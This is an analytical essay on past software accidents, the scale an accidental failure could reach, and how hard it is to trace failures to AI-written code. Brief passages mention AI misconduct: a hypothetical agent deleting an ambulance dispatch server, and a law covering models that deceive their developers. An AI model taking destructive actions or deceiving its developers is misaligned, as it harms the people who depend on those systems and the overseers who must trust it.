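Misplaced trust in software is just as common. The makers of the Therac-25 and Uber's engineers each gave up an independent safeguard because they expected new software to replace it. The staff in Panama trusted a diagram their software displayed, and FirstEnergy's operators trusted a screen that showed no alarms over phone calls from neighboring utilities.

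### Leveson's account of software accidents

Leveson thinks coding errors get too much attention. She and Turner call the Therac-25 unusual because coding errors were involved. They argue that most computer-related accidents stem from requirements that omit something or mishandle some condition. MCAS fits this view well, as does Ariane 5, whose guidance unit followed a specification that ignored the new rocket's flight path.

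NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) similarly rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed" and blames the decisions of people and organizations. FirstEnergy deserves that blame because it had let the trees grow too tall, but NERC had no standard for trimming them at the time.

This argument can be taken too far, because a correct clock calculation would have removed the Patriot's problem whatever else the Army did wrong, even if better organizations might have prevented every accident in the table. Still, if Leveson is right about most accidents, the AI Kleppmann hopes for, which proves its code correct, would address only part of the danger.

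Leveson's advice to keep hardware safeguards has had limited effect. In *The Therac-25*, a review written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson says that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A backup controlled by software may not be an independent safety layer.

### How far the record applies to AI

AI-written control software is ordinary code, so most of these accidents could happen again in nearly the same form. A coding agent might reuse a routine that had worked on an older rocket, as Ariane's engineers did. AI could also have prevented some of these accidents. It could have repeated the Panama calculations by another method in seconds, and a proof tool would probably have caught Ariane's conversion error, because proving that a number fits its format requires stating how large the number can get.

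Learned controllers differ more from the older cases because a neural network that misjudges a pedestrian has no single faulty line to correct. Engineers eventually reproduced the faults in the Therac-25, Ariane 5 and FirstEnergy's alarms, and found the code responsible. Developers can retrain a neural network, but they will find it harder to show that retraining fixed the problem without causing another.

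Software also changes faster than it used to. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf War, and each installation put a battery out of action for at least an hour or two. Companies can now change software many times a day, which gives them less time to learn how each version behaves.

### How selective reporting biases the list

The record is too selective to give an accident rate. It contains famous failures but leaves out the millions of flights and treatments in which control software worked, or prevented an accident that a person would have caused. It also contains few near misses, and the Lion Air flight of October 28 is well known only because the same plane crashed the next day.

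The records of even some famous cases are incomplete. Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so only partial information exists about how the machine's makers developed its software. American commanders in the Gulf didn't attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Army learned about the clock problem from Israeli units that did use recorders.

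Selection also makes the faults look easier to find than they were. An accident enters the list only after investigators trace it to software, so the list would omit deaths caused by a defect nobody could identify, which might be attributed to human error or bad luck. If learned controllers cause more failures that investigators can't explain, the published record could look reassuring even as the actual harm grows.

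## Whether an accident could reach catastrophic scale

An accidental software failure could plausibly cost more than $100 billion. It would be much harder for one to kill many thousands of people. That would probably take a blackout of a week or more across a large country, a shorter one in extreme heat, or a release of poison beside a crowded city.

No known software failure has killed even 1,000 people. The worst known accidents killed hundreds, and the CrowdStrike outage cost more than $5 billion with no confirmed deaths. The 2003 blackout may have killed more than the estimated 90 people, since that estimate covers only New York City. If the death rate had been the same across the whole affected area, where 50 million people lived, the toll would have been about 560.

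### A simple model of loss

The loss from an outage depends on how many systems fail, how long they stay down, and how much harm each one does per hour:

loss = systems affected × hours × harm per hour

Harm per hour can rise as backups run out. A hospital that loses power may be almost unaffected while its generator runs, then have to evacuate patients when the fuel is gone. A company may lose little on the first day but lose its customers in the second week.

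The CrowdStrike outage gives rough starting values for estimating financial losses. Parametrix estimated that it cost large American companies $5.4 billion. If the worldwide loss was three times that, or about $16 billion, and the average computer was down for 24 hours, the outage cost about $79 per hour of downtime for each of the 8.5 million computers affected.

Suppose none of the 8.5 million affected computers had worked for a week. Or suppose the faulty file had ruined the built-in code that computers need to start, and companies had to replace every affected machine at $1,000 each. The world makes roughly 250 million PCs a year, so 8.5 million is about 12 days' production. If companies replaced the machines at a steady pace over six weeks, the average machine would be out of use for 21 days.

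| Case | Average time out | Loss at a constant hourly rate | Loss if the rate doubles after two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage | 1 day | $16 billion | $16 billion |
| Week-long outage | 7 days | $113 billion | $194 billion |
| Machines beyond repair | 21 days | $349 billion | $657 billion |

The last column is probably too high. It shows losses reaching about $32 billion a day, a tenth of the world's economic output, when less than 1% of Windows computers fail. Companies would replace their most important machines first and move urgent work to those that still worked. But moving work gets harder as more machines fail, so an update that broke ten times as many computers could do more than ten times the damage.

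### Texas, February 2021

The model can't predict how many people a longer CrowdStrike outage would kill, because nobody measured how many the real one killed. Long blackouts are a better guide. Researchers usually estimate the toll of a blackout as excess deaths, meaning deaths above the expected number.

In February 2021 a winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid. Roughly 12 million people lost power over five days, according to *Changing sensitivity to cold weather in Texas power demand*. The LBJ School at the University of Texas cites estimates of economic losses as high as $130 billion.

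Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the state counted 246 deaths, including 161 from exposure to cold and 19 from carbon monoxide. Another 25 people died when existing illnesses got worse, for example because they couldn't get dialysis or oxygen. According to The Texas Tribune (2022), the state relied on death certificates, reporting forms and informal reports that it could verify, a method that can easily miss deaths such as a heart attack in a freezing house.

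BuzzFeed News (2021) used deaths from 2015 to 2019 to predict how many Texans would normally have died that week, and excluded deaths from COVID-19. It estimated 702 excess deaths, with a range of 426 to 978. The researcher Ariel Karlinsky separately estimated 814, according to HPPR's *Texas has an official death count from the 2021 blackout* (2022). Karlinsky found no similar rise in neighboring states, where the weather was also bad but the power stayed on.

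Nursing homes allow a closer comparison, because only some of the homes in each storm lost power. In Texas, 231 of 1,174 homes lost power or water, and *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* links these losses to about 1.3 extra deaths per 1,000 residents. In Florida after Hurricane Irma, residents of homes that lost power were roughly 25% more likely to die within a week, according to *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*. The homes that lost power may have differed in other ways, but both results suggest that the outages killed people who would otherwise have survived the storms.

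### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's electric grid in September 2017. Restoring power to most residents took more than 200 days, and only nine of the island's 68 hospitals had it back after a month, according to *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure*. The outage meets the essential-services part of the definition of a catastrophic loss, although no software caused it.

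For months, the official death count from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico was 64. Kishore, Marqués and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households and estimated 4,645 excess deaths by the end of December 2017. The range was wide, from 793 to 8,498, because the households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane, and each one represented about 350 in the whole population. Relatives blamed about a third of the deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

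Puerto Rico's governor commissioned George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which used death records instead of a survey. It estimated 2,975 excess deaths by February 2018, with a range of 2,658 to 3,290. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) counted only 1,650 more deaths than in the same months a year earlier.

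Most of the gap between the last two figures probably comes from migration. About 8% of the population left the island, which should have lowered the number of deaths, but a simple comparison with the previous year doesn't account for this. The George Washington University estimate does, and it uses far more data than the survey, so it is the best of the three.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

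The blackout in Spain and Portugal lasted about ten hours. In its official investigation, ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and generators that disconnected in Spain. As voltage rose, generators disconnected, which pushed the voltage higher and caused more disconnections. Digital Substation puts the first disconnections at 12:32 and the full blackout at 12:33:29.

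Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain, most of them among women aged 85 or older, but found no clear increase in Portugal. The mild weather probably limited the number of deaths. Fumes and fires from makeshift lighting, heating and power caused four of the eight deaths that officials confirmed in the two countries.

The blackout also interrupted Spain's system for monitoring deaths. Registries couldn't send in their records for a few days, according to García-García and colleagues. The delay didn't affect the final count, but in a longer blackout officials might not learn how many people were dying in time to help.

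### How long a blackout would have to last

The table divides each toll by the number of people affected and the days they spent without power.

| Blackout | People affected | Time without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | 1–2 days | 90 | 6–11 |
| Texas, 2021 | 12 million | up to 5 days | 702 | at least 12 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017 | 3.3 million | 84 days on average by the end of December | 2,975 | at most 11 |
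| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 55 million | about 10 hours | about 170 | 8 |

The rates are similar, given how different the events were. This may be partly luck, since the range for Spain alone runs from about 1 to 13. Puerto Rico's figure also includes people who died because of blocked roads or dirty water. Still, ten deaths per million people per day is a reasonable starting point.

At that rate, a blackout affecting 50 million people would kill 10,000 in 20 days. If the rate tripled after four days because hospitals and care homes ran out of generator fuel, the blackout would kill that many in just over nine days. The table doesn't show such a rise, but Puerto Rico received generators and other help from the mainland. A country with no power anywhere would have to wait for help from abroad.

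Extreme heat could make a much shorter blackout catastrophic. *How Blackouts during Heat Waves Amplify Mortality and Morbidity Risk* (Stone, Gronlund and colleagues, 2023) simulated a five-day heat wave in three American cities. In its blackout scenario, every home loses power for 48 hours and gets it back over the next 72.

| City | Deaths with power | Deaths with the blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 2 | 6 |
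| Detroit | 107 | 221 |
| Phoenix | 19 | about 13,250 |

Phoenix is so much worse because it is hotter and almost every home depends on air conditioning. In the model, about 800,000 people there need emergency care, but the city has fewer than 3,000 emergency beds.

The Phoenix figure is probably too high. In the simulation, everyone stays at home for all five days, with no evacuation and no cooling centers. The researchers also had to estimate deaths from indoor heat using records of outdoor heat, mostly from times when air conditioning worked. They compare their result with the death rate among homeless people in the Phoenix area, about 1.6% in 2021, but those deaths occurred over a whole warm season. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, a two-day failure in one city would kill more than 1,000 people.

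### Bhopal and the limits of a single site

A faulty controller can release only the energy or poison held at its site, and it can harm only the people whom that release reaches. The worst industrial accident on record gives an idea of that limit.

On the night of December 2, 1984, water entered a tank holding about 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a toxic liquid, at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. The tank overheated and gas drifted over the crowded neighborhoods beside the plant. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and some estimates exceed 15,000. Software had no known part in the disaster. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while its critics blamed poor maintenance and design.

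Managers had shut off the plant's refrigeration unit, which was meant to keep the tank cool. The scrubber failed to neutralize the escaping gas, the flare that was meant to burn it was disconnected for repairs, and the water sprays couldn't reach high enough to bring it down.

A learned controller could cause another Bhopal only at a plant that held as much poison as close to as many people. The controller would have to overheat the tank, and the independent safety layer and the scrubber and flare that treat escaping gas would all have to fail. Suppose the controller overheats the tank once a century, and the safety layer, scrubber and flare each fail one time in 50. If these failures are unrelated, the plant would have a disaster on average once every 12.5 million years.

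The equipment at Bhopal did not fail independently, because all of it had been neglected at one struggling plant. If a plant has a 1 in 100 chance of being in that state, the disaster happens once in 10,000 years. If one bad update made the controllers at 100 plants with those odds overheat their tanks on the same day, one plant on average would release its gas. A shared fault makes a disaster like Bhopal much more likely, but many of the plants would have to be neglected for the toll to be much larger.

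Dams hold far more energy than chemical tanks. In December 2005, loose sensors at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri gave readings that were too low, so the pumps kept filling a mountaintop reservoir until it overflowed and its wall collapsed. The backup sensors were mounted too high to stop the pumps. More than a billion gallons of water ran down the mountain and swept away a family of five, who all survived. Few other people were in the water's path, but the same failure above a town could have killed hundreds or thousands.

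### What insurers' scenarios assume

Insurers have published estimates of financial losses much larger than any that software has caused so far. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model a cyberattack on a major payments system. It estimated that the attack would cost the world economy $3.5 trillion over five years, or about 0.6% of world output in that period. Estimates for different versions of the scenario ranged from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion.

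The probabilities are less clear. Lloyd's gives the mildest version a 3.32% chance of happening within five years but also calls it a 1-in-30-year event, which would mean a 3.3% chance each year, or about 16% over five years. Lloyd's handles more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance, so it gains if companies take the risk seriously.

CIR Magazine's *Lloyd's tool depicts systemic risk scenario born out of major cyber attack* describes a Lloyd's scenario of simultaneous, highly sophisticated attacks on several financial companies. The worst case in a British government scenario for the financial system is also an attack, according to The Record's *Lloyd's of London finds hypothetical cyberattack could cost world economy $3.5 trillion*.

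An accident could match these scenarios only by chance. Attackers can choose companies that don't share any software and hit them all on the same day, while an accident would need a common supplier or defect to affect them all. Attackers can also destroy backups and break the systems again after a repair. If they did so twice, a one-week outage would last three weeks. After an accident, engineers can restore a system as soon as they understand the fault, and they can share the repair openly.

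An accidental failure can also take longer to fix, because engineers may lose time looking for an intruder, as Cloudflare's did in 2025.

Past insurance payouts don't help much in estimating the worst case. Fortune (2024) reports two forecasts of insured losses from the CrowdStrike outage, the higher of which was $400 million to $1.5 billion. Even the top of that range is less than a third of what Parametrix estimated the outage cost large American companies alone.

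### How an accident could last for weeks

The best argument that an accident could become catastrophic is that the repair might depend on the systems that have failed. Restarting a dead grid, known as a black start, begins with a few power stations that can start without outside electricity. As their operators reconnect each area, they have to talk to each other and match supply to demand, which requires working phones, control software and staff who know the procedure.

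A power outage could last weeks instead of a day if engineers don't find the fault before the phone network's backup batteries run out. Suppose a shared defect shuts down a country's grid control centers, and the phone network's batteries last eight hours. If engineers find the fault in six hours, they can send the repair to every site and restore power that night. If they need ten, the phones are dead, and they have to carry the repair to hundreds of sites by road. Some of them may not get there, because fuel stations can't pump fuel without electricity.

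Dependence on AI could make a blackout worse in a way that past blackouts didn't test. Operators may have lost their manual skills after years of using AI. Engineers who rely on coding agents to find faults may not be able to reach them, because the agents usually run in distant data centers that need power and a network connection.

Software can also damage equipment. In a 2007 US government test, engineers wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing its circuit breakers out of step with the grid. The test demonstrated an attack, and protective devices normally prevent this kind of damage, but a faulty controller could in principle send the same commands. Large transformers often take a year or more to replace, so if an accident destroyed dozens of them, fixing the software would not be enough to restore power.

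### Why most accidents would be much shorter

Most software faults leave the equipment intact, and engineers can reverse them. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file in 78 minutes, and nearly all its customers' computers were working again within ten days. Puerto Rico's blackout lasted months because the hurricane had destroyed the grid.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal is good evidence that a grid can recover quickly from a total shutdown. Power Peak Digest reports that some of the first black start attempts failed, but operators had fully restored Portugal's transmission network by 00:22 the next morning and Spain's by 04:00. They had help from the connections to France and Morocco, which an island grid wouldn't have.

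Variety in equipment also limits how much damage an accident can do. A large country's power stations, hospitals and waterworks use equipment of different ages from many suppliers, and some of it still works by hand. A defect that stopped a fifth of these facilities would be very expensive, but the rest could keep people alive. This protection weakens if a few AI models write the code for all the suppliers, or if one company's controllers become standard.

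Quick recovery seems much more likely than a collapse lasting weeks. A long collapse would require several things to go wrong together, and no software accident has yet come close to causing one. But it wouldn't require an attacker, and it is most plausible in a small country with one grid and few suppliers, or in a hot city in summer.

### Evidence that would change the estimate

Grid companies already run black-start drills, in which they practice restarting power stations. The most useful test would be to run these drills with the phone network, the main control software and all AI tools switched off. If crews still restored power within a day, a catastrophic blackout caused by software would look very unlikely. If they got stuck because a password or a manual was on a server they couldn't reach, the case that a long collapse could happen would be much stronger.

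Hospitals could report how long their generators have run under full load, and how much fuel they could get if every hospital needed it at once. Regulators could list the plants that hold enough poison to kill thousands of people, and check whether those plants' safety layers share a supplier, a network or a maintenance team with the main controls.

Researchers could also estimate excess deaths after every large software outage, as they now do after blackouts. In a country with 1,000 deaths a day, a 1% rise is ten extra deaths a day, which is too few to distinguish from chance in one outage but might show up in combined data from 50. If deaths per day climbed steadily as outages got longer, 10,000 deaths would take less than the estimated 20 days, but it would take longer if they leveled off as people found other ways to cope.

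## Whether a failure can be traced to AI-written code

The first large accident caused by AI-written code could happen without the public learning that AI wrote the code. After an outage, companies usually explain what broke, but they seldom say who or what wrote the faulty part, and their own engineers may not know. When Amazon and Microsoft denied that AI-written code had caused their outages, nobody outside the companies could check.

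To link a failure to AI-written code, an investigator has to find the fault, find the change that introduced it, and find out who or what wrote that change.

### From the repair back to the fault

Most programmers store their code in Git, a program that keeps every earlier version. Each saved change, called a commit, has a date, a message and an author's name. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed each line.

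The SZZ algorithm, named after the three researchers who introduced it in 2005, uses these records to find where a defect came from. It starts with the commit that fixed the defect, takes the lines that commit deleted or changed, and finds the earlier commit that last changed each one. If an engineer fixes the boiler rule by changing 0.2 back to 2, SZZ finds the commit that introduced 0.2.

SZZ works badly when the fault is missing code. The repair for CrowdStrike's missing bounds check could consist entirely of new lines, which would leave SZZ with no old line to look up. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2023) tested six versions of the algorithm on 76,046 repairs to Linux, whose developers record which commit each repair corrects. The algorithms found between 40% and 60% of the commits that caused the faults, and a similar share of their identifications were correct.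 SZZ could not trace about 17% of the repairs.

AI agents are better at tracing a bug to the change that caused it, because they can search a project's history the way a developer would. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) beat the best earlier method by up to 27% on a measure that counts both missed causes and changes wrongly blamed. The gain was largest when the cause was in a different file from the repair.

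After a billion-dollar accident, engineers would search for weeks and probably find the faulty change, as engineers did after the 2003 blackout. Finding out whether a person or an AI wrote it may be harder, because more searching won't help if nobody kept a record.

### An edited draft

Suppose a card-payments company asks a coding agent for a routine that sets each card's renewal date one year ahead. The agent's draft adds 1 to the year, and a check a few lines later changes February 29 to March 1. No comment explains the check. A second AI reviews and approves the draft.

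An engineer then tidies the draft, deletes the check because it looks unnecessary, and saves the result as a single commit under her own name. The next year a colleague reformats the file. On February 29, 2028, the routine tries to use February 29, 2029, which doesn't exist, and crashes. The repair adds the missing check.

| Question | Answer in the company's records | What happened |
|---|---|---|
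| Who wrote the routine? | the engineer | an agent wrote it and the engineer edited it |
| Who last changed the line that crashed? | her colleague | he changed only the spacing |
| Who deleted the check? | no answer, because nobody had committed the check | the engineer |
| Who approved the code? | an AI reviewer | the AI approved an earlier draft that still had the check |

SZZ finds nothing here because the repair only adds lines. The agent's session log, if the company kept it, is the only evidence that the check ever existed.

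AI reviewers are already common enough to make this plausible. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) identified about 2.8 million proposed changes written by AI agents on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and 12 AI agents that review code there. It also found that account names alone don't reliably show which agent did what, because some agents work through the user's own account.

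### Marks that coding agents leave

The simplest evidence that an AI agent wrote code is a mark in the commit itself, though some agents leave none. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), agents can add themselves as co-authors at the end of the commit message or, less commonly, appear as the main author.

Users can also remove the marks. In *Agent or Human?*, Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note that Claude Code lets users replace its credit line with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its line off. Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in its code editor in three consecutive releases, so a rise or fall in marked commits may reflect a new default. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) adds that commit authors supply their own identifying details and that an agent's name can match a real person's.

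A project's commit history can understate how much of its code AI wrote. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a set of computer-checked mathematical proofs in which AI generated all the code, but only 28.4% of the 2,778 commits carry an agent's name. Early in the project, agents used the login details of the computers they ran on, so Git credited their work to people.

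If AI-written code were marked just as incompletely elsewhere, and an automated search found the commit that introduced a defect half the time, the search would link only about 14% of defects in AI-written code to AI.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

A project can ask its contributors to disclose their use of AI. Linux is a good test of this because its developers already keep unusually careful records of which commit caused which bug. In September 2026, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by: LLM" line to any change that AI had helped with. It also barred AI agents from signing off on changes, so a person must sign off and take full responsibility for the code.

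The rule previously required the name and version of the model. Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, recalled in July 2026 that one reason was to let developers find a model's commits if it turned out to be prone to particular security flaws. He wasn't sure this would ever be useful. Later that month, he circulated a change that dropped the model's name, arguing that it gave AI companies free advertising and added little information (Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*). He also said that at least one maintainer was removing the lines altogether.

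Other developers wanted to drop the requirement because the data were "flawed at best". Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected that the lines were already useful for many changes he reviewed. By November, the Linux kernel documentation's page about AI assistants no longer mentioned the line.

The records went largely unused even while the rule was in place. Linus Torvalds joked that AI had made a September test release unusually large. The Next Web's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* noted that anyone could have counted the lines, but nobody had. The count would have been too low anyway, because disclosure was voluntary.

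Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, suggested a more informative format that records what the AI did, as in "LLM [design, codegen, tests]". In the payments example, this would show that AI wrote the first draft, but not that a person later deleted the check.

### Guessing from the code itself

If nothing marks a commit as AI-written, a classifier can estimate from the code whether it was. Horikawa and colleagues tested several classifiers on a collection of 7.8 million commits, after removing the marks left by AI agents. About 6% of the commits in the test were by agents. Only a third of the commits that the best detector flagged were by agents.

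Detection relied mostly on the length of the message and the size of the change. In a typical project, the median message from Claude Code had 73 words, compared with 10 for people, so an engineer who rewrites the message removes much of the evidence. The detectors also did worse on agents they had not been trained on, which is a problem because new agents appear every few months.

The true precision may be higher than a third, because the researchers counted every unmarked commit as human-written. Some of the apparent false alarms were probably written by AI.

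An investigator usually cares about one faulty line, but classifiers that detect AI-written code are least reliable on single lines. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports that a classifier wrongly flagged 17% of lines in human-written code, compared with 9% to 10% of longer blocks. If it catches 80% of AI-written lines, a flagged line has about an 82% chance of being AI-written at a company where AI wrote half the code, but only a 23% chance where AI wrote 6%.

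*AICD Bench* (2026), a collection of two million code samples, found that detectors do particularly badly on code that mixes human and AI work. *Droid* (2025) found that detection gets harder as more of the human-written code is kept. Companies are moving toward having people and agents edit the same files, so classifiers will be least useful on the code that investigators most need to classify. They can suggest which commits to examine first, but they are too unreliable to settle a dispute about a particular failure.

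### Counting published vulnerabilities

The best attempt to trace real defects to AI is Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar*, which tracks publicly announced vulnerabilities. According to its description of its method, it looks for the commit that fixed each vulnerability, uses SZZ-style tracing to find the commit that caused it, and checks that commit for the marks of 40 AI coding tools. It then uses a language model to judge whether the marked commit introduced the flaw or only touched the same file.

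By March 24, 2026, the project had found 78 vulnerabilities introduced by AI-written code, 43 of them rated high or critical. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* gives an earlier total of 74, with 18 from 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026, including 35 from March. AI tools were spreading quickly, so the increase doesn't show that their code was getting worse.

The true number is almost certainly higher. The project had scanned 46,831 security notices but could trace a repair for only about 11,000 of them (24%). It can't examine closed-source code, and it misses code from AI tools that leave no mark. Hanqing Zhao, the project's founder, estimates in Infosecurity's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* that the real total for open-source software is 400 to 700. His example is OpenClaw, an AI agent project with more than 300 security notices. Its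 developers rely heavily on AI but have removed most of the marks, so his team could confirm only about 20 cases.

Individual entries can still be wrong because a small model judges the causes. The public databases also contain made-up vulnerabilities. *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI invented 54 of 55 vulnerabilities from a single source, and that these reached the US government's official database. The Radar is partly protected because it needs a real repair to trace.

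The count can't show whether AI writes safer code than people, because many of the notices concern code written before agents existed. The 78 cases are about 0.7% of the notices with a traceable repair, while Zhao says Claude Code alone made more than 4% of public commits on GitHub in one month, a comparison that seems to favor AI.

The Radar covers only vulnerabilities, which is the larger problem for the prediction about accidents. It would not include a bug in a bank's date routine, however many payments the bug blocked.

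### Authorship and cause

Even if an investigator proves that AI wrote the faulty line, the failure may have had more to do with testing, permissions or how the company released the code. For example, a simple test would have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, whoever wrote the faulty file.

An investigator can ask whether a failure this large would have happened if a competent person had done the AI's part of the work, with the same tests, permissions and rollout. If so, AI wrote the code but made little difference. The investigator should also ask whether the failure would have happened if AI had done the same work but the company's safeguards had functioned. If both answers are no, the AI and the missing safeguard were each necessary for the failure, as they probably were in Amazon's December 2025 outage.

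In the payments example, the agent's draft was correct, and a person broke it by deleting a check. But a competent programmer might have used a standard date function, which would have left no separate check to delete. The AI reviewer made no difference because it never received the final version.

An investigator could test by experiment whether using AI led to the defect. Suppose an agent is given the original task 100 times and produces the same defect 60 times, while only five of 100 programmers produce it. An agent about as careful as the programmers would have produced only five of those 60 defects, so there is roughly a 92% chance that the original defect would not have occurred without AI. If 50 of the programmers produced the defect, the chance would be about 17%.

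This experiment needs the same model, instructions and surrounding code, so a record that mentions only an "LLM" wouldn't be enough. That is a better reason to name the model than either of the reasons Corbet's colleagues debated. The model may also have been withdrawn by the time a latent defect appears.

### Who has to report what

Most new AI laws would not require anyone to report an ordinary bug in AI-written code. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". The term covers harm from the law's narrowly defined catastrophic risks, injuries caused by a loss of control or by stolen or altered models, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar but allows only 72 hours.

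The leap-year failure fits none of these categories. An agent that deleted an ambulance dispatch server might count as a loss of control if someone died. But the duty falls on the company that made the model, and the company that used it has the evidence.

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of accident. It requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to report malfunctions that directly or indirectly cause death, serious damage, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They generally have 15 days to report, but only two days for infrastructure disruptions. A learned controller that serves as a safety component of a power grid would be high-risk. The requirement doesn't apply to a payments routine written by AI, because the routine itself is not an AI system.

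The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. A separate duty to report serious incidents already applies to makers of the most powerful general-purpose models. That duty includes harm caused "indirectly", so it might cover a death caused by code that such a model wrote, but the model's maker would first have to find out about it.

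The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the maker was negligent. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. This helps victims, but the maker is liable whether a person or an AI wrote the code, so the court has little reason to establish which did. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as a shop's lost sales.

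Industry-specific rules cover more ordinary failures. US banks must notify their regulator of a serious computer disruption within 36 hours, whether or not it involved an attack. The table shows how the main rules would apply to two invented accidents.

| Rule | AI-written date routine blocks a bank's payments for a day | Learned safety controller blacks out a region |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | no report | no report |
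| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | no report | report, once the postponed rules apply |
| EU Product Liability Directive | no compensation for purely financial loss | compensation for injuries and damage to personal property |
| US bank notification rule | report | no report, unless the blackout disrupts a bank |

Accident investigators in specific industries could fill part of this gap. In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and some road accidents, and the Chemical Safety Board investigates chemical accidents. Both can examine software and demand records, but they can't obtain a record of which code AI wrote if the company never made one. No similar body routinely investigates failures of business software. The fullest accounts of the CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare outages came from the companies responsible.

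### Labels taken from the news

Incident databases can't make up for missing evidence if they rely on news reports. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Causes Production Failure and Employee Firing at Indian Startup* describes a developer who lost his job after releasing AI-written code that broke his company's live system. The OECD's monitor labeled this an AI incident because a news article explicitly attributed the failure to AI-written code. AI wrote the monitor's explanation, which classed the startup's system as "critical infrastructure".

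The story may well be true, but the label adds no evidence, because nobody at the monitor examined the code or asked whether better testing would have prevented the failure. The survey of Japanese engineers got its label the same way.

A monitor like this can also miss real cases. If a company blames "a software update" and no journalist mentions AI, the text contains nothing for the system to detect. A rise in labeled incidents could therefore mean that AI is failing more often, or that journalists have started asking whether AI was involved.

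### Records that would make the prediction testable

Horikawa and colleagues recommend that coding agents record their authorship when they commit code, because nobody can reliably recover it later. For the prediction, each record would need to include the model and version, the agent's original draft, the edits people made to it, and the exact code each reviewer approved. It would also need to show which tests the company ran, what access the agent had, and how the company released the change.

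Companies would have to keep these records for years. A leap-year fault can stay hidden for almost four years, so a company that deletes its agents' logs after 90 days would lose the evidence long before the failure. Logs may contain trade secrets and customers' data, but companies could store them privately and open them to an independent investigator only after a large loss. Such losses are rare, so investigators would never read most logs.

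Forecasters would also need to agree beforehand on which failures count. They could record separately whether AI wrote the faulty code and whether the failure would probably have happened without AI, and put failures with missing records in their own category. Suppose ten large software failures occur by 2035, and investigators trace two to AI-written code, rule it out in three, and can't determine whether AI wrote the code in the other five. The number of AI-linked failures would be between two and seven. If one of the five undetermined failures came before the first large AI-assisted attack and both confirmed ones came after it, nobody could say whether the prediction had come true.
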